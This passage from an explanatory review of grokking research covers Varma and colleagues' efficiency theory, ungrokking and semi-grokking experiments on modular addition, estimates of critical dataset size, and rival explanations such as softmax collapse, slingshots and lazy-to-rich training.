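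Memorising random labels may also differ from memorising real sums in some relevant way, as Shah has acknowledged. A network that memorises real sums can store one answer for both a + b and b + a, but random labels usually give the two sums different answers. With 30% of the table in the training set, this shortcut would reduce the number of separate facts by about 15%, so random labels may slightly overstate the parameter norm that memorisation requires. During training on real sums, the memorising circuit also shares weights with a partly built generalising circuit, which a network trained on random labels doesn't have.

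The measurements fit the mathematical model less well. The model assumes a power law, in which a circuit's norm is proportional to its logit raised to the power 1/κ. On logarithmic axes, this would give straight lines with the same slope for every circuit. Shah later wrote that the team had at first expected real networks to follow such a law, but that almost all their evidence, including the efficiency measurements, seemed to falsify it. He said they might have overlooked a confounding factor or measured the wrong quantity. He also said that their attempts at quantitative predictions had failed, and that he had learned not to make them yet.

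The dataset-size argument still holds despite this failure, because it compares the norms that two circuits need to produce the same logit and doesn't depend on a particular formula for how norm grows with logits. The isologit curves make the same comparison directly from the data. Together, the argument and the curves still support a crossover. However, the theorem's exact division of strength between the circuits and its threshold at κ = 2 are no longer supported. Without them, the theory can't predict whether a network near D_crit will end up with one circuit or a mixture of the two.

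The prediction that D_crit does not depend on weight decay is also less secure without the power law. Suppose the memorising circuit needs a norm of 10 for a logit of 5 and a norm of 30 for a logit of 10, while the generalising circuit needs 12 and 20. The memorising circuit is then more efficient at the lower logit and less efficient at the higher one. Since weight decay affects how large the logits become, it could change which circuit is more efficient, and so change D_crit. This can't happen under the power law, because both norms grow by the same factor as the logit increases. Without the power law, the prediction has to be established by experiment, which Varma and colleagues did by training grokked networks further on less data.

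### Other estimates of the threshold

Most other researchers measure the smallest training set on which a network generalises, without comparing norms. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, define the critical size as the smallest number of examples with which average test accuracy reaches its final level. For addition with moduli of 113 or close to it, the estimates are as follows:

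| Source | Criterion | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, further training of a grokked network | About 70% test accuracy | 800–1,000 |
| Varma and colleagues, random initial weights | About 70% test accuracy | About 2,000 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Full test accuracy | About 2,000 |
| *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, width 64 | Near-perfect test accuracy | About 3,000 |
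| *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, width 32 | Near-perfect test accuracy | About 4,000 |
| *When Data Falls Short* | Any grokking within 15,000–30,000 epochs | More than 25% of the pairs, about 2,900 for modulus 107 |

Much of the spread comes from the criteria. Near-perfect accuracy requires the generalising circuit to clearly dominate, which takes more data than merely matching the memorising circuit's efficiency. Training length also matters. *When Data Falls Short* calls generalisation impossible at or below 25% of the pairs, but one of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised fully from 12% of them after about 18 million epochs. The 25% threshold therefore probably reflects the length of the runs more than the relative efficiency of the circuits.

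Model size also affects the threshold, though not always in the same direction. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* tested seven network widths on addition modulo 113, with 11 seeds for each combination of width and dataset size, and found that wider networks needed fewer examples. Zhu and colleagues found that wider networks needed more when they trained transformers to judge whether IMDB film reviews were positive. To induce grokking, they started the weights at ten times their usual size. A wider network then has more weight norm to reduce, so it may have needed longer training instead of more data. The threshold was also less distinct on text than on addition. On Yelp reviews, cutting the training set to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5%.

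The amount of training data needed also depends on the task. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* trained its very small transformer on formulas with four digits as inputs, such as a·b + c·d. The network needed about 10% of the possible inputs for modulus 7 and 20–40% for modulus 10, although these thresholds rest on only three to five seeds per setting. With 2,000 examples, raising the modulus from 8 to 10 cut the number of successful runs from ten out of ten to three or four, while changing the formula made almost no difference. In a task with three inputs, however, the larger modulus did better. At 30% coverage, no run succeeded for modulus 5 and all ten did for modulus 6.

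The efficiency theory doesn't obviously predict a higher threshold for a larger modulus. Choosing one of ten answers takes more information than choosing one of seven, so each memorised example should require more parameter norm, which should lower D_crit. If efficiency sets these thresholds, the norm of the generalising circuit must rise faster with the modulus than the norm needed per memorised example. Alternatively, the runs with larger moduli may have needed more than the 1,500 epochs allowed.

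The amount of information in each training signal matters as well as the number of examples. In *When Data Falls Short*, a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 was the teacher for a network learning addition modulo 107. The student learned partly by matching the teacher's output probabilities, a technique called knowledge distillation, and generalised from 20% of the pairs. Without the teacher, it failed to generalise from that many pairs even after 30,000 iterations. A list of probabilities is harder to memorise than a single answer, which may make memorisation less efficient, and the teacher may also pass on some of the rule's structure.

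Other work derives thresholds from the process of learning instead of the final norm. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) proves how many samples a network needs to keep the generalising features it has learned, which gives a boundary between memorisation and generalisation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures how long a network takes to generalise on division with half the table in the training set, and compares this with how long it takes to fit an equally large set of random labels. The time to fit random labels grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the data to the network's storage capacity, which the paper puts at 0.785 bits per parameter.

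This comparison also implies an upper limit on the training set size at which grokking occurs. With enough data, memorising becomes slower than learning the rule, and the delay disappears. From experiments with primes up to 139, the paper predicted that no network size would grok consistently above a prime of about 168, or roughly 14,000 training examples. In later tests, five combinations of network size and prime still grokked consistently at primes of 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. The efficiency theory has no such limit, because it compares the efficiency of finished circuits and not the time needed to learn them.

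More data does not always make generalisation faster. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* describes transformers trained to fill in the table of scores that a standard algorithm uses to align two strings of letters, such as DNA sequences. They reached high test accuracy in the fewest steps at an intermediate dataset size, and needed more steps when given more examples. There was no such slowdown on three-digit multiplication.

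The same study added four random bits, which no rule could predict, to the end of each correct table. The networks took longer to memorise these bits as the training set grew, and with larger training sets they learned the whole table before the four bits. The experiment measures memorisation inside a network that is also learning a rule, which Varma and colleagues' random-label networks could not do. However, it measures how many training steps memorisation takes, not the parameter norm it requires.

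## Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If memorising a small training set takes less norm than computing the rule, a network that has already grokked should lose the rule if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking. Near the critical training-set size, where the two circuits are equally efficient, a network might end up with some of each, which they called semi-grokking. They predicted both effects from their theory before looking for them, and knew of no earlier report of either.

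### Ungrokking

If a network has learned addition modulo 113 from the whole table and most of the table is then removed from its training set, it still answers every remaining example correctly, so its cross-entropy hardly changes. But weight decay still applies, and a different circuit may now produce the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. In the earlier example with D_crit at 1,000, memorising 250 examples takes only half the norm of the rule, so gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the memorising circuit and weakening the generalising one. Test accuracy then falls while training accuracy stays at 100%, which is the reverse of grokking.

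Varma and colleagues trained transformers on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on a small subset until the accuracy settled. They varied the size of the subset and the strength of weight decay. Since the first stage covered every pair, the networks had already trained on the second stage's test pairs and answered them correctly.

The networks stayed accurate on larger subsets, but their test accuracy fell almost to zero on the smallest ones. This drop happened within a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay nearly coincided.

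A more detailed sweep used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs (3% to 12% of the table), each about 25% larger than the one before, with ten random seeds per size. Every run began at 100% test accuracy. Training on the smallest subsets reduced it to a poor level, while some runs on mid-sized subsets settled at intermediate accuracies, such as about 70% with 800 to 1,000 pairs. Accuracy therefore falls gradually as the subset shrinks, though over a range of sizes that is small compared with the whole table. When the runs are grouped by parameter norm, final accuracy rises smoothly with the number of examples.

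The theory alone doesn't give the dataset size at which this should happen, as Varma acknowledged to Filan, but the measured norms give a rough estimate, which Shah explained to the software company Arize AI. Generalising networks usually had norms between 27 and 33, and networks trained on random labels reached that range at 500 to 1,000 examples, so D_crit should lie between those sizes. Accuracy falls in about the same place. The agreement is only weak evidence for the theory because the estimate spans a factor of two, but it has some value because the estimate came from networks that had never learned the rule and so could not have lost it.

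Without the power law, D_crit need not be independent of weight decay, but in these experiments weight decay had no visible effect on the dataset size at which accuracy fell. It should still affect how fast accuracy falls. Varma told Filan he was fairly sure that ungrokking takes longer with weaker weight decay, but the team did not publish that result.

Long training alone doesn't damage the generalising circuit. In comments on the post announcing Varma and colleagues' paper, Shah wrote that grokked networks did not ungrok when the dataset stayed the same, though the team often trained them for much longer than grokking took.

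The team repeated the experiment on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and permutation groups, training for 100,000 further steps on each reduced training set. In many cases test accuracy dropped below 100%, often nearly to zero. For most tasks, the drop came at the same training set size regardless of the strength of weight decay. Some exceptions may have occurred because runs with weak weight decay had not finished ungrokking when training stopped.

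### How ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting

Researchers have known since the late 1980s about catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on something new can abruptly lose what it learned before. Varma told Filan that reviewers kept asking how ungrokking differed from this, until the team added a section on the question to a newer version of the paper. The team treats ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting for which their theory makes more precise predictions.

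Catastrophic forgetting typically follows training on new examples. In *When Data Falls Short*, for example, a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 continued training on addition modulo 107. It quickly learned the new task and almost immediately forgot the old one. The new examples pair the same numbers with different answers (60 + 60 is 7 modulo 113 but 13 modulo 107), which explains the forgetting without any difference in efficiency. In ungrokking, by contrast, the training set only shrinks, and the rule the network has learned remains correct for every example left.

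The efficiency theory also makes two predictions that forgetting in general gives no reason to expect. First, the network should forget little if the remaining dataset is larger than D_crit and much if it is smaller, whereas ordinary forgetting would presumably increase gradually as the old data are removed. Second, the strength of weight decay should not change how much the network finally forgets.

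Filan asked whether the theory explains a known remedy, elastic weight consolidation, which slows changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Varma thought it did not explain it directly, because the remedy seems to assume that different abilities depend on different weights, and his team makes no such claim about the two circuits. Whether the remedy would prevent ungrokking is an open question.

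### Why the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it

Near D_crit, the outcome depends on κ, the number that links a circuit's norm to its output in the mathematical model. If κ is 2 or more, a single circuit dominates, and the network either groks as usual or doesn't grok at all. Which circuit dominates might depend on the random initialisation, or it might always be the memorising one because the network learns it first.

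If κ is below 2, the loss is lowest with a mixture of the memorising and generalising circuits. Neither circuit dominates on unseen pairs, so test accuracy should end up at an intermediate level. The memorising circuit still develops first, so test accuracy rises to that level late, as in grokking.

The model can also show how wide the zone of balance would be. If the memorising norm grows with the square root of the number of examples, the theorem gives

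$$\frac{w_{\text{gen}}}{w_{\text{mem}}} = \left(\frac{D}{D_{\text{crit}}}\right)^{\frac{\kappa}{2-\kappa}}$$

With D_crit at 1,000, the strength of the generalising circuit relative to the memorising one is then:

| Training examples | κ = 1.2 | κ = 1.8 | κ above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.35 | 0.002 | Memorising circuit only |
| 800 | 0.72 | 0.13 | Memorising circuit only |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | Either circuit alone |
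| 1,250 | 1.4 | 7.5 | Generalising circuit only |
| 2,000 | 2.8 | 512 | Generalising circuit only |

At κ = 1.2, the circuits stay fairly close in strength from 800 to 1,250 examples, but at κ = 1.8, one circuit is much stronger than the other at each end of that range. Circuits of similar strength give intermediate accuracy because, in real networks, the correct answer's logit varies from pair to pair.

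These numbers are only an illustration, since real networks don't seem to follow the power law they are based on. The intermediate accuracies in the ungrokking runs are better evidence that mixtures occur. They were also a reason to look for semi-grokking, although reaching a mixture from random weights is much harder.

### The search for semi-grokking

The delay before generalisation grows so steeply as the training set shrinks that a run at D_crit might never finish. Varma and colleagues put D_crit well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. The efficiency of both circuits also varies with the random seed, so each run has its own critical size. Near that size, a small difference in efficiency between the circuits changes test accuracy a lot.

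The team therefore trained networks on datasets somewhat larger than their estimate of D_crit, using ten seeds at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. They hoped that a few networks would by chance learn an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising one, making the two circuits similarly efficient at a size where training was still feasible.

Of these 200 runs, at least six were clearly semi-grokking when training stopped, including one that reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling test accuracy for millions of epochs, or rose in several steps, before generalising perfectly.

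The team describes one such run, which was hand-picked, in detail. The network had 1,532 training examples, 12% of the table. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the parameter norm suddenly dropped and test accuracy rose to 100%. At 32 million epochs the test loss rose again, and the team does not know why. The standard run of Nanda and colleagues, which had two and a half times as many examples, generalised after roughly 10,000 epochs.

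Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does. Training should settle at the mixture described in the theorem, but the plateau at 55% accuracy did not last. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the runs still at a middling accuracy would also have grokked fully with more training. They suggest that a network can learn several generalising circuits, and that the more efficient ones take longer to learn. Each rise in accuracy would then mark a switch to a more efficient circuit. Varma told Filan that this stepwise switching is a sign that gradient descent does not find the best solution from every starting point.

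The sudden drop in norm fits this account, because a more efficient circuit needs less norm to produce the same logits. However, the account was proposed as speculation after the runs had been seen. It could be tested in modular addition, where the network's key frequencies, or their relative strengths, should change at the same moment as each step if a new circuit is taking over.

In the run that ended at 83%, test accuracy also appeared to spike several times before settling, and training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. The paper explained neither. Shah later told Arize AI that the spikes in the paper's plots probably came from a bug the team had found in its graphing code. He had no specific hypothesis about the training loss, but thought the fluctuation was probably related to the similar efficiency of the two circuits, and that noise in training might make gradient descent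 switch between them.

Because semi-grokking is hard to produce, the team looked for it only in modular addition. The ungrokking experiments on other tasks suggest that mixtures exist there too. Varma doubted that semi-grokking would appear often in realistic settings. It requires two distinct families of circuits with nearly equal efficiency and nothing useful in between, and enough training time to find the generalising one. A realistic task usually has many families of circuits that each partly solve it.

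### The threshold depends on where training starts

The dataset size needed to reach a given accuracy differs between training from random weights and ungrokking. An accuracy of about 70% took roughly 2,000 examples from random weights but less than half as many in ungrokking. Varma and colleagues therefore call D_crit oversimplified, since the two sizes should match if it were a fixed property of the task.

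The gap could arise partly because a network trained on the full table may find a more efficient generalising circuit than one trained on an eighth of it, and a more efficient circuit can persist on fewer examples without being replaced by memorisation. The figure of 2,000 also comes from an unusual run, because the search deliberately used dataset sizes at which only networks with an atypical balance of efficiencies would semi-grok. A typical network would probably have a lower threshold.

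Limited training time also widens the gap between the two estimates. A network that starts from random weights may end training at a middling accuracy because it has not yet learned a better circuit, which makes the threshold look too high. The threshold can also look too low, because a network that starts from the rule may still be losing it when training ends. The ungrokking estimate is probably closer to the dataset size at which the best solutions are equally efficient, because networks that started from the rule ended with a lower training loss.

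That difference in loss suggests that the networks trained from random weights were stuck. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats grokking as a case of hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on where it started as well as on its present conditions. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid below its freezing point until something triggers freezing. In this account, a network stays in a low-accuracy state until random fluctuations carry it over a barrier in the loss. The fluctuations come from computing each update on a random batch of examples, and they grow with the learning rate and shrink with the batch size. The waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier relative to the size of the fluctuations.

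Hysteresis would explain why one network can memorise and another generalise after training on the same data. But Varma and colleagues computed every update from the entire training set, so the proposed source of noise can't have freed their networks from the state they were stuck in. A slowly growing circuit could free a network without noise.

### Later experiments near the threshold

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* reports independent confirmation of semi-grokking. Networks of width 64 trained on 2,000 to 3,000 examples of addition modulo 113 generalised partially, long after they had fitted their training data. This range is just below the critical dataset size the paper gives for that width.

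The paper averages its results over 11 seeds, however, and an average can look like semi-grokking when no single network is in that state. If half the networks reach 100% and the rest stay near zero, the mean is about 50%. Results from Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, show how easily this could happen. They trained 16 networks on addition modulo 113 at each of three training fractions, for up to 40,000 epochs:

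| Share of the table | Training examples | Networks that reached 99% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 3,190 | 0 of 16 |
| 30% | About 3,830 | 11 of 16 |
| 40% | About 5,110 | 16 of 16 |

At 30%, the eleven successful networks alone would put the mean accuracy at almost 70%, even if the other five had got everything wrong. Confirming semi-grokking therefore requires the curves of individual runs, which Varma and colleagues plotted for all 200 of theirs. (Opus and Lu call their own grokking rates descriptive, because they changed the split of the data along with the training fraction.)

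The zero at 25% may be the result of short training, not of memorising being more efficient there. Those networks had twice as many examples as the one that generalised from 1,532, but they were trained for 40,000 epochs instead of many millions. Zhu and colleagues likewise report that networks trained on less than a critical amount of data only memorise, and that with plenty of data the number of steps to generalise falls from 3,500 to 500. When an experiment starts from random weights, it is hard to tell whether training disfavours the generalising circuit or just takes too long to learn it. Ungrokking experiments can separate the two because the network already has the generalising circuit when the dataset is reduced.

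The same distinction matters for *When Data Falls Short*, which aimed to produce grokking below the critical size. Its student network learned from 20% of the pairs with help from a grokked teacher. That is still about 2,290 examples, more than twice the number at which Varma and colleagues' networks lost a rule they had already learned. The generalising circuit may well have been the more efficient one throughout, in which case the teacher helped the student find it sooner. The result is therefore compatible with the efficiency theory, and it doesn't show that a network can keep the rule when memorising takes less norm.

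The study also included a larger network trained on addition modulo 113 and modulo 107 at once. With ordinary training, the network failed to generalise whenever either task had too few examples. When trained only on the outputs of networks that had grokked each task, it generalised with as little as 25% of the pairs for the second modulus, although its accuracy at that level was not perfect. The paper attributes this to the teacher network, which had itself learned from scarce data.

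In another experiment, the network that had grokked modulo 113 was then trained on the new modulus with a teacher model. It kept nearly all its accuracy on the old task and did well on the new one with only 10% of the pairs, or about 1,140 examples. This fits the finding that a network needs far less data if it starts from a generalising solution. With training sets below the supposed critical size, its accuracy levelled off at about 92% and then jumped to 100% at around 28,000 steps. This resembles the temporary plateaus in the semi-grokking runs, but the training signal was different, and nobody has compared the circuits involved.

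Independent evidence on ungrokking is scarcer. *When Data Falls Short* mentions the effect in its review of earlier work but doesn't test it. Its forgetting experiment changed the modulus, so it doesn't show what happens when examples are removed and nothing else changes.

### Further predictions

Varma told Filan about a prediction he had thought of only a few days earlier. If a circuit's norm grows with its output in a way that favours mixtures, some memorisation should remain even with large training sets, leaving a small but permanent gap between training and test performance. The best mixture in the simulation has such a gap, and Varma said that real networks do too.

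A gap alone is weak evidence, because an imperfect generalising circuit would cause one too. Varma also proposed a stronger test, using the measured efficiencies of the two circuits to predict the gap at any dataset size. With the simulation's settings, the square-root assumption and a D_crit of 1,000, the gap in cross-entropy should shrink from about 0.028 at 4,000 examples to 0.006 at 9,000. An actual test would need measured norms. The team's earlier attempts at quantitative predictions failed, so success here would strengthen the theory considerably.

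Filan suggested the other prediction, which is that networks grokking without weight decay should also ungrok if some other pressure favours the generalising circuit. To test this, an experimenter would let a network grok without weight decay, then train it further on subsets of different sizes and look for a threshold. Varma agreed that the theory predicts one, but added that dataset size might not be the right quantity to vary, depending on what replaces parameter norm as the measure of efficiency. He said the measure might instead be how many parameters a circuit occupies or how well it withstands interference from other circuits.

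A threshold in this experiment would be strong evidence that efficiency matters beyond weight decay. Not finding one would be harder to interpret. Without weight decay, a network that already fits the reduced training set receives only very small gradients, so it might keep the rule just because its weights barely change. Filan also suggested that gradient descent may minimise the norm better than it minimises other quantities that could determine efficiency. The network might then never reach its most efficient solution.

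No published test of either prediction seems to have appeared by late 2026, apart from Varma's own remark about the gap.

It is also unclear how these effects change with model size. In the discussion of Varma and colleagues' post, a reader asked whether ungrokking might disappear in larger networks. Shah replied that he strongly expected no major qualitative change, except that semi-grokking might sometimes not occur. He did expect D_crit to shift, possibly so far that researchers would need harder tasks than modular addition to see the effects. He thought a first set of experiments would take his team about a week, but that working out what the results meant in general could take months or years. The team had already moved on to other work.

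## Other proposed mechanisms and grokking without weight decay

Networks can grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues' best-known run, on division modulo 97, used none, and later experiments found the same effect in several other settings. The efficiency explanation relies on weight decay to move a network from memorising to generalising, so it cannot account for these cases alone. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, but do not think it is wrong. They suspect that gradient descent itself slightly favours the generalising circuit, in addition to the effect of weight decay. Grokking would then slow as weight decay weakens, but would still occur without it.

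### Efficiency without a penalty

An implicit bias is a tendency of a training method to reach one solution when the loss alone would allow several. One such bias closely matches efficiency. Let m be the margin, the smallest gap on any training example between the right logit and the highest wrong one. In a network of L layers without constant terms, the normalised margin is

$$\gamma(\theta) = \frac{m(\theta)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^{L}}$$

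and scaling the weights up or down leaves it unchanged. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li showed that gradient descent goes on increasing this ratio after training accuracy has reached 100%, a result that Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, build on.

A circuit with a high normalised margin is efficient because it produces large logits from a small norm. If one circuit in a two-layer network reaches a margin of 1 with a norm of 1, and another needs a norm of 2 to reach the same margin, dividing each margin by the squared norm gives normalised margins of 1 and 0.25. Gradient descent therefore tends to favour the first circuit without any penalty on the weights, even while the norm keeps growing, because only this ratio matters.

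But this bias acts extremely slowly. In the simplest models, the cross-entropy falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps. Raising the margin from 10 to 20 divides the loss by about 22,000, so reaching 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 10. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues that grokking with cross-entropy and plain gradient descent, but no weight decay, would take about 10^100 steps. The bias that Varma and colleagues invoke in their reply is real, but far too weak to explain the observed cases by itself.

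### Rounding errors in the softmax

Prieto and colleagues, at Imperial College London, found another obstacle in the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In the common float32 format, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. The softmax adds up the exponentials of all the logits, so once the correct logit is about 16 above the others, rounding can remove the other exponentials from the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient on the correct logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

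Their first remedy is StableMax, which replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1 - x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The difference is large. Suppose again that there are 113 possible answers and that the 112 wrong ones have a logit of 0:

| Correct logit | Exact softmax loss | Softmax loss in float32 | StableMax probability | StableMax loss |
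|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 8.9% | 2.41 |
| 25 | 0.0000000016 | 0 | 18.8% | 1.67 |
| 100 | About 4 × 10⁻⁴² | 0 | 47.4% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 0 | 89.9% | 0.11 |

In float32, the loss on such an example rounds to zero at a logit of 25 with the ordinary softmax, but is still substantial at a logit of 100 with StableMax.

Prieto and colleagues trained a simple network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. When they trained it on 40% of the pairs, softmax collapse set in before test accuracy had improved. On larger training sets, the network began to generalise, then stopped when the collapse began. Computing the softmax in float64, which keeps more digits, delayed this stop, while the less precise float16 made it happen sooner. They also took a network that was generalising and removed the gradient on the correct answers at epoch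 6,000, and its progress stopped in much the same way.

These results help explain why grokking without weight decay seems to need a larger training set. Memorising a small set is easy, so the logits reach the limit early. With StableMax, networks trained on the same 40% of the pairs did grok without regularisation, and their weight norm rose substantially as they trained. The output weights of the grokked networks were concentrated on a few frequencies, as in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Prieto and colleagues call this evidence superficial, but it suggests that weight decay is not needed to produce the waves.

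The collapse happens because the logits keep scaling up after training accuracy has reached 100%. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. In the output layers, they measured a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 between the updates and the direction of pure scaling, where 1 would mean that the updates only scaled the logits.

Their second remedy, an optimiser called ⊥Grad, removes this part of the gradient:

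$$\nabla_{\perp}\mathcal{L} = \nabla\mathcal{L} - \left(\frac{\theta \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}}{\theta \cdot \theta}\right)\theta$$

Suppose a network has two weights, 3 and 4, and gradient descent would move them in the direction (6, 13). The part of this movement that only scales up the weights is (8.4, 11.2). ⊥Grad discards that part and keeps the remaining (−2.4, 1.8), which is at right angles to the weights. A network trained with ⊥Grad reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, and its training and test accuracy rose almost together. It generalised sooner than a network trained with the best weight decay setting found.

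⊥Grad is also the closest existing experiment to training at a fixed norm, because small steps at right angles to the weights hardly change their length. In the example, a step of one hundredth of (−2.4, 1.8) takes the norm from 5 to 5.00009. At a fixed norm, a network that already fits its data can lower its cross-entropy only by becoming more efficient, that is, by getting larger margins from the same norm. ⊥Grad prevents the network from simply scaling up its weights, so training moves toward efficient solutions from the start. The result therefore shows that a shrinking norm is unnecessary, but it gives no reason to think that efficiency is irrelevant.

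Prieto and colleagues hold that gradient descent would reach the general solution by default, and that weight decay mainly keeps the logits small enough for learning to continue. They say the network first lowers its loss by scaling up its weights, and that updates in other directions take over only once the growing penalty cancels the gain. Varma and colleagues describe the same balance between cross-entropy and penalty, but they argue that weight decay selects the generalising circuit rather than just stopping the network from getting stuck.

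The choice of inputs also affects the delay. Modular addition experiments normally give each number a separate input, which makes individual pairs easy to recognise and store. Prieto and colleagues instead represented each number as a random string of 14 binary digits. Training and test accuracy then rose together, without regularisation. In terms of the efficiency theory, the memorising circuit no longer develops before the generalising one.

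### Slingshots

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, had already studied grokking without weight decay, using the division task and nearly the same network and settings as Power and colleagues. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. Between those points, training went through repeated cycles in which the norm of the last layer's weights grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and the norm levelled off. Thilak and colleagues called each cycle a slingshot.

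The network's internal features hardly changed while the norm grew, then changed quickly at the spike, and test accuracy usually jumped at the same time. Thilak and colleagues report that without explicit regularisation, grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots. The effect appeared with Adam and closely related optimisers, but not with gradient descent, with or without momentum.

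To test the link between slingshots and grokking, they varied ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the recent size of the gradient before dividing by the total. For a steady gradient of 0.0000001, an ε of 10⁻⁸ gives a step of about 91% of the learning rate, while an ε of 10⁻⁵ gives only about 1%. Larger values of ε produced fewer slingshots and later grokking. At 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps.

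This test is less decisive than it looks, because a large ε shrinks every late update, not only the ones that cause spikes. Prieto and colleagues found that too large an ε can by itself stop learning, even before softmax collapse. The network with ε = 10⁻⁵ may have failed because its weights had almost stopped changing.

For several years nobody had a firm explanation for the spikes. Thilak and colleagues suspected that the weights drift into a sharply curved region of the loss and get flung out of it. Nanda and colleagues suspected numerical error, and Prieto and colleagues speculated that slingshots help a network to escape softmax collapse. *Grokking or Glitching?* traces them to rounding errors in the loss, through the following steps:

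1. In exact arithmetic, the upward pull on the correct logit equals the combined downward push on the wrong ones. Softmax collapse rounds the pull to zero but leaves the small pushes in place.
2. The output weights for all answers therefore drift in a common direction. The features feeding into them drift the opposite way, each drift strengthens the other, and both grow exponentially.
3. This growth eventually shrinks the margin on some training examples, and the gradient on their correct logits comes back.
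4. By then Adam has been dividing by extremely small numbers, so the returning gradient causes a huge step, typically about 50 times the size of the one in the previous epoch. The loss jumps to the level of random guessing.

The evidence for this sequence is strong. The spikes disappeared when Hanqing Liu and colleagues trained in float64, and also when they computed only the loss in float64 and kept the weights in float32. In their runs on modular division, each spike came with a step up in test accuracy.

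Slingshots therefore cover training with cross-entropy and an adaptive optimiser but no weight decay, a setting that the efficiency theory leaves open. Power and colleagues' division run used this setting, so rounding errors may have contributed to its late generalisation. Slingshots can't explain grokking in general, because most of Varma and colleagues' networks grokked without them. Large steps in weight space let a network leave the memorised solution, but they don't explain why it then settles on a general one. Some bias, perhaps towards a high normalised margin, must make that outcome more likely.

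### From lazy to rich training

Some cases of grokking without weight decay are unaffected by rounding errors. The clearest are in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues at Harvard. They used plain gradient descent and mean-squared error, a loss that measures the squared distance between the network's outputs and their targets. Overshooting a target raises this loss, so the network can't keep lowering it by scaling up its outputs.

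Training is lazy when the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear function of them:

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

Here w₀ stands for the initial weights. The network can still fit its data, but only by recombining the features it started with. In rich training, the features change to suit the task.

A model with two weights, u and v, and the output uv shows how large initial weights produce laziness. If both weights start at 10, raising the output by 1 means moving each to about 10.05, a change of half a percent. The gradient on each weight equals the other weight, so it barely changes, and the model is effectively linear. If both weights start at 0.1, the same increase means moving each to about 1.005. The gradients grow tenfold along the way, so the linear approximation fails.

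Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits its training data lazily, with unsuitable features, and learns better ones later. They analysed this in a two-layer network that had to learn the square of its input's component along one hidden direction. With D input dimensions, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. For 100 dimensions, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100, ignoring constant factors. With a number of examples in between, the network can generalise only after it has changed its features.

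In this model, the sources of the test error can be tracked separately. The initial features favoured linear functions, so the network first fitted the data partly with a linear function, although the target had no linear component. Test loss rose as this component of the network grew, and fell later, when it faded and the weights lined up with the hidden direction.

Two settings controlled the delay. One was α, a factor that multiplies the network's output and makes training lazier as it increases. The team divided the learning rate by α² so that early training ran at the same pace for every α. A large α lengthened the delay, and a small one removed it. The other was how well the initial features suited the target. Poorly suited features lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, because the network had to learn better ones.

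The team also found grokking on addition modulo 23, in a two-layer network of width 100 trained on 90% of the pairs without weight decay. The norm rose, so the general solution had a larger norm than the network started with. They regard this as a counterexample to the efficiency explanation, although they accept Varma and colleagues' other two ingredients and match them to the lazy and rich phases.

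This objection is stronger than similar ones based on cross-entropy. With mean-squared error, any two solutions that fit the training data well produce nearly the same outputs, so comparing their norms is close to comparing their efficiency. But a network without weight decay also keeps any part of its random initial weights that isn't useful, so its total norm is a poor measure of how much norm the memorising or the generalising circuit needs. The experiments show that a network can move to the general solution with no pressure towards small weights, but not which circuit weight decay would favour.

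Kumar and colleagues also tested their idea on the transformer from Nanda and colleagues' work, this time with AdamW, cross-entropy and weight decay. With α at 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, the network grokked after a long delay. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 as well brought it back. They interpret this to mean that weight decay pushes a network out of lazy training, because it changes all the weights regardless of what keeps the features constant. However, the linear approximation broke down early in training, well before the transformer grokked. They conclude that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for this kind of delay but not necessary.

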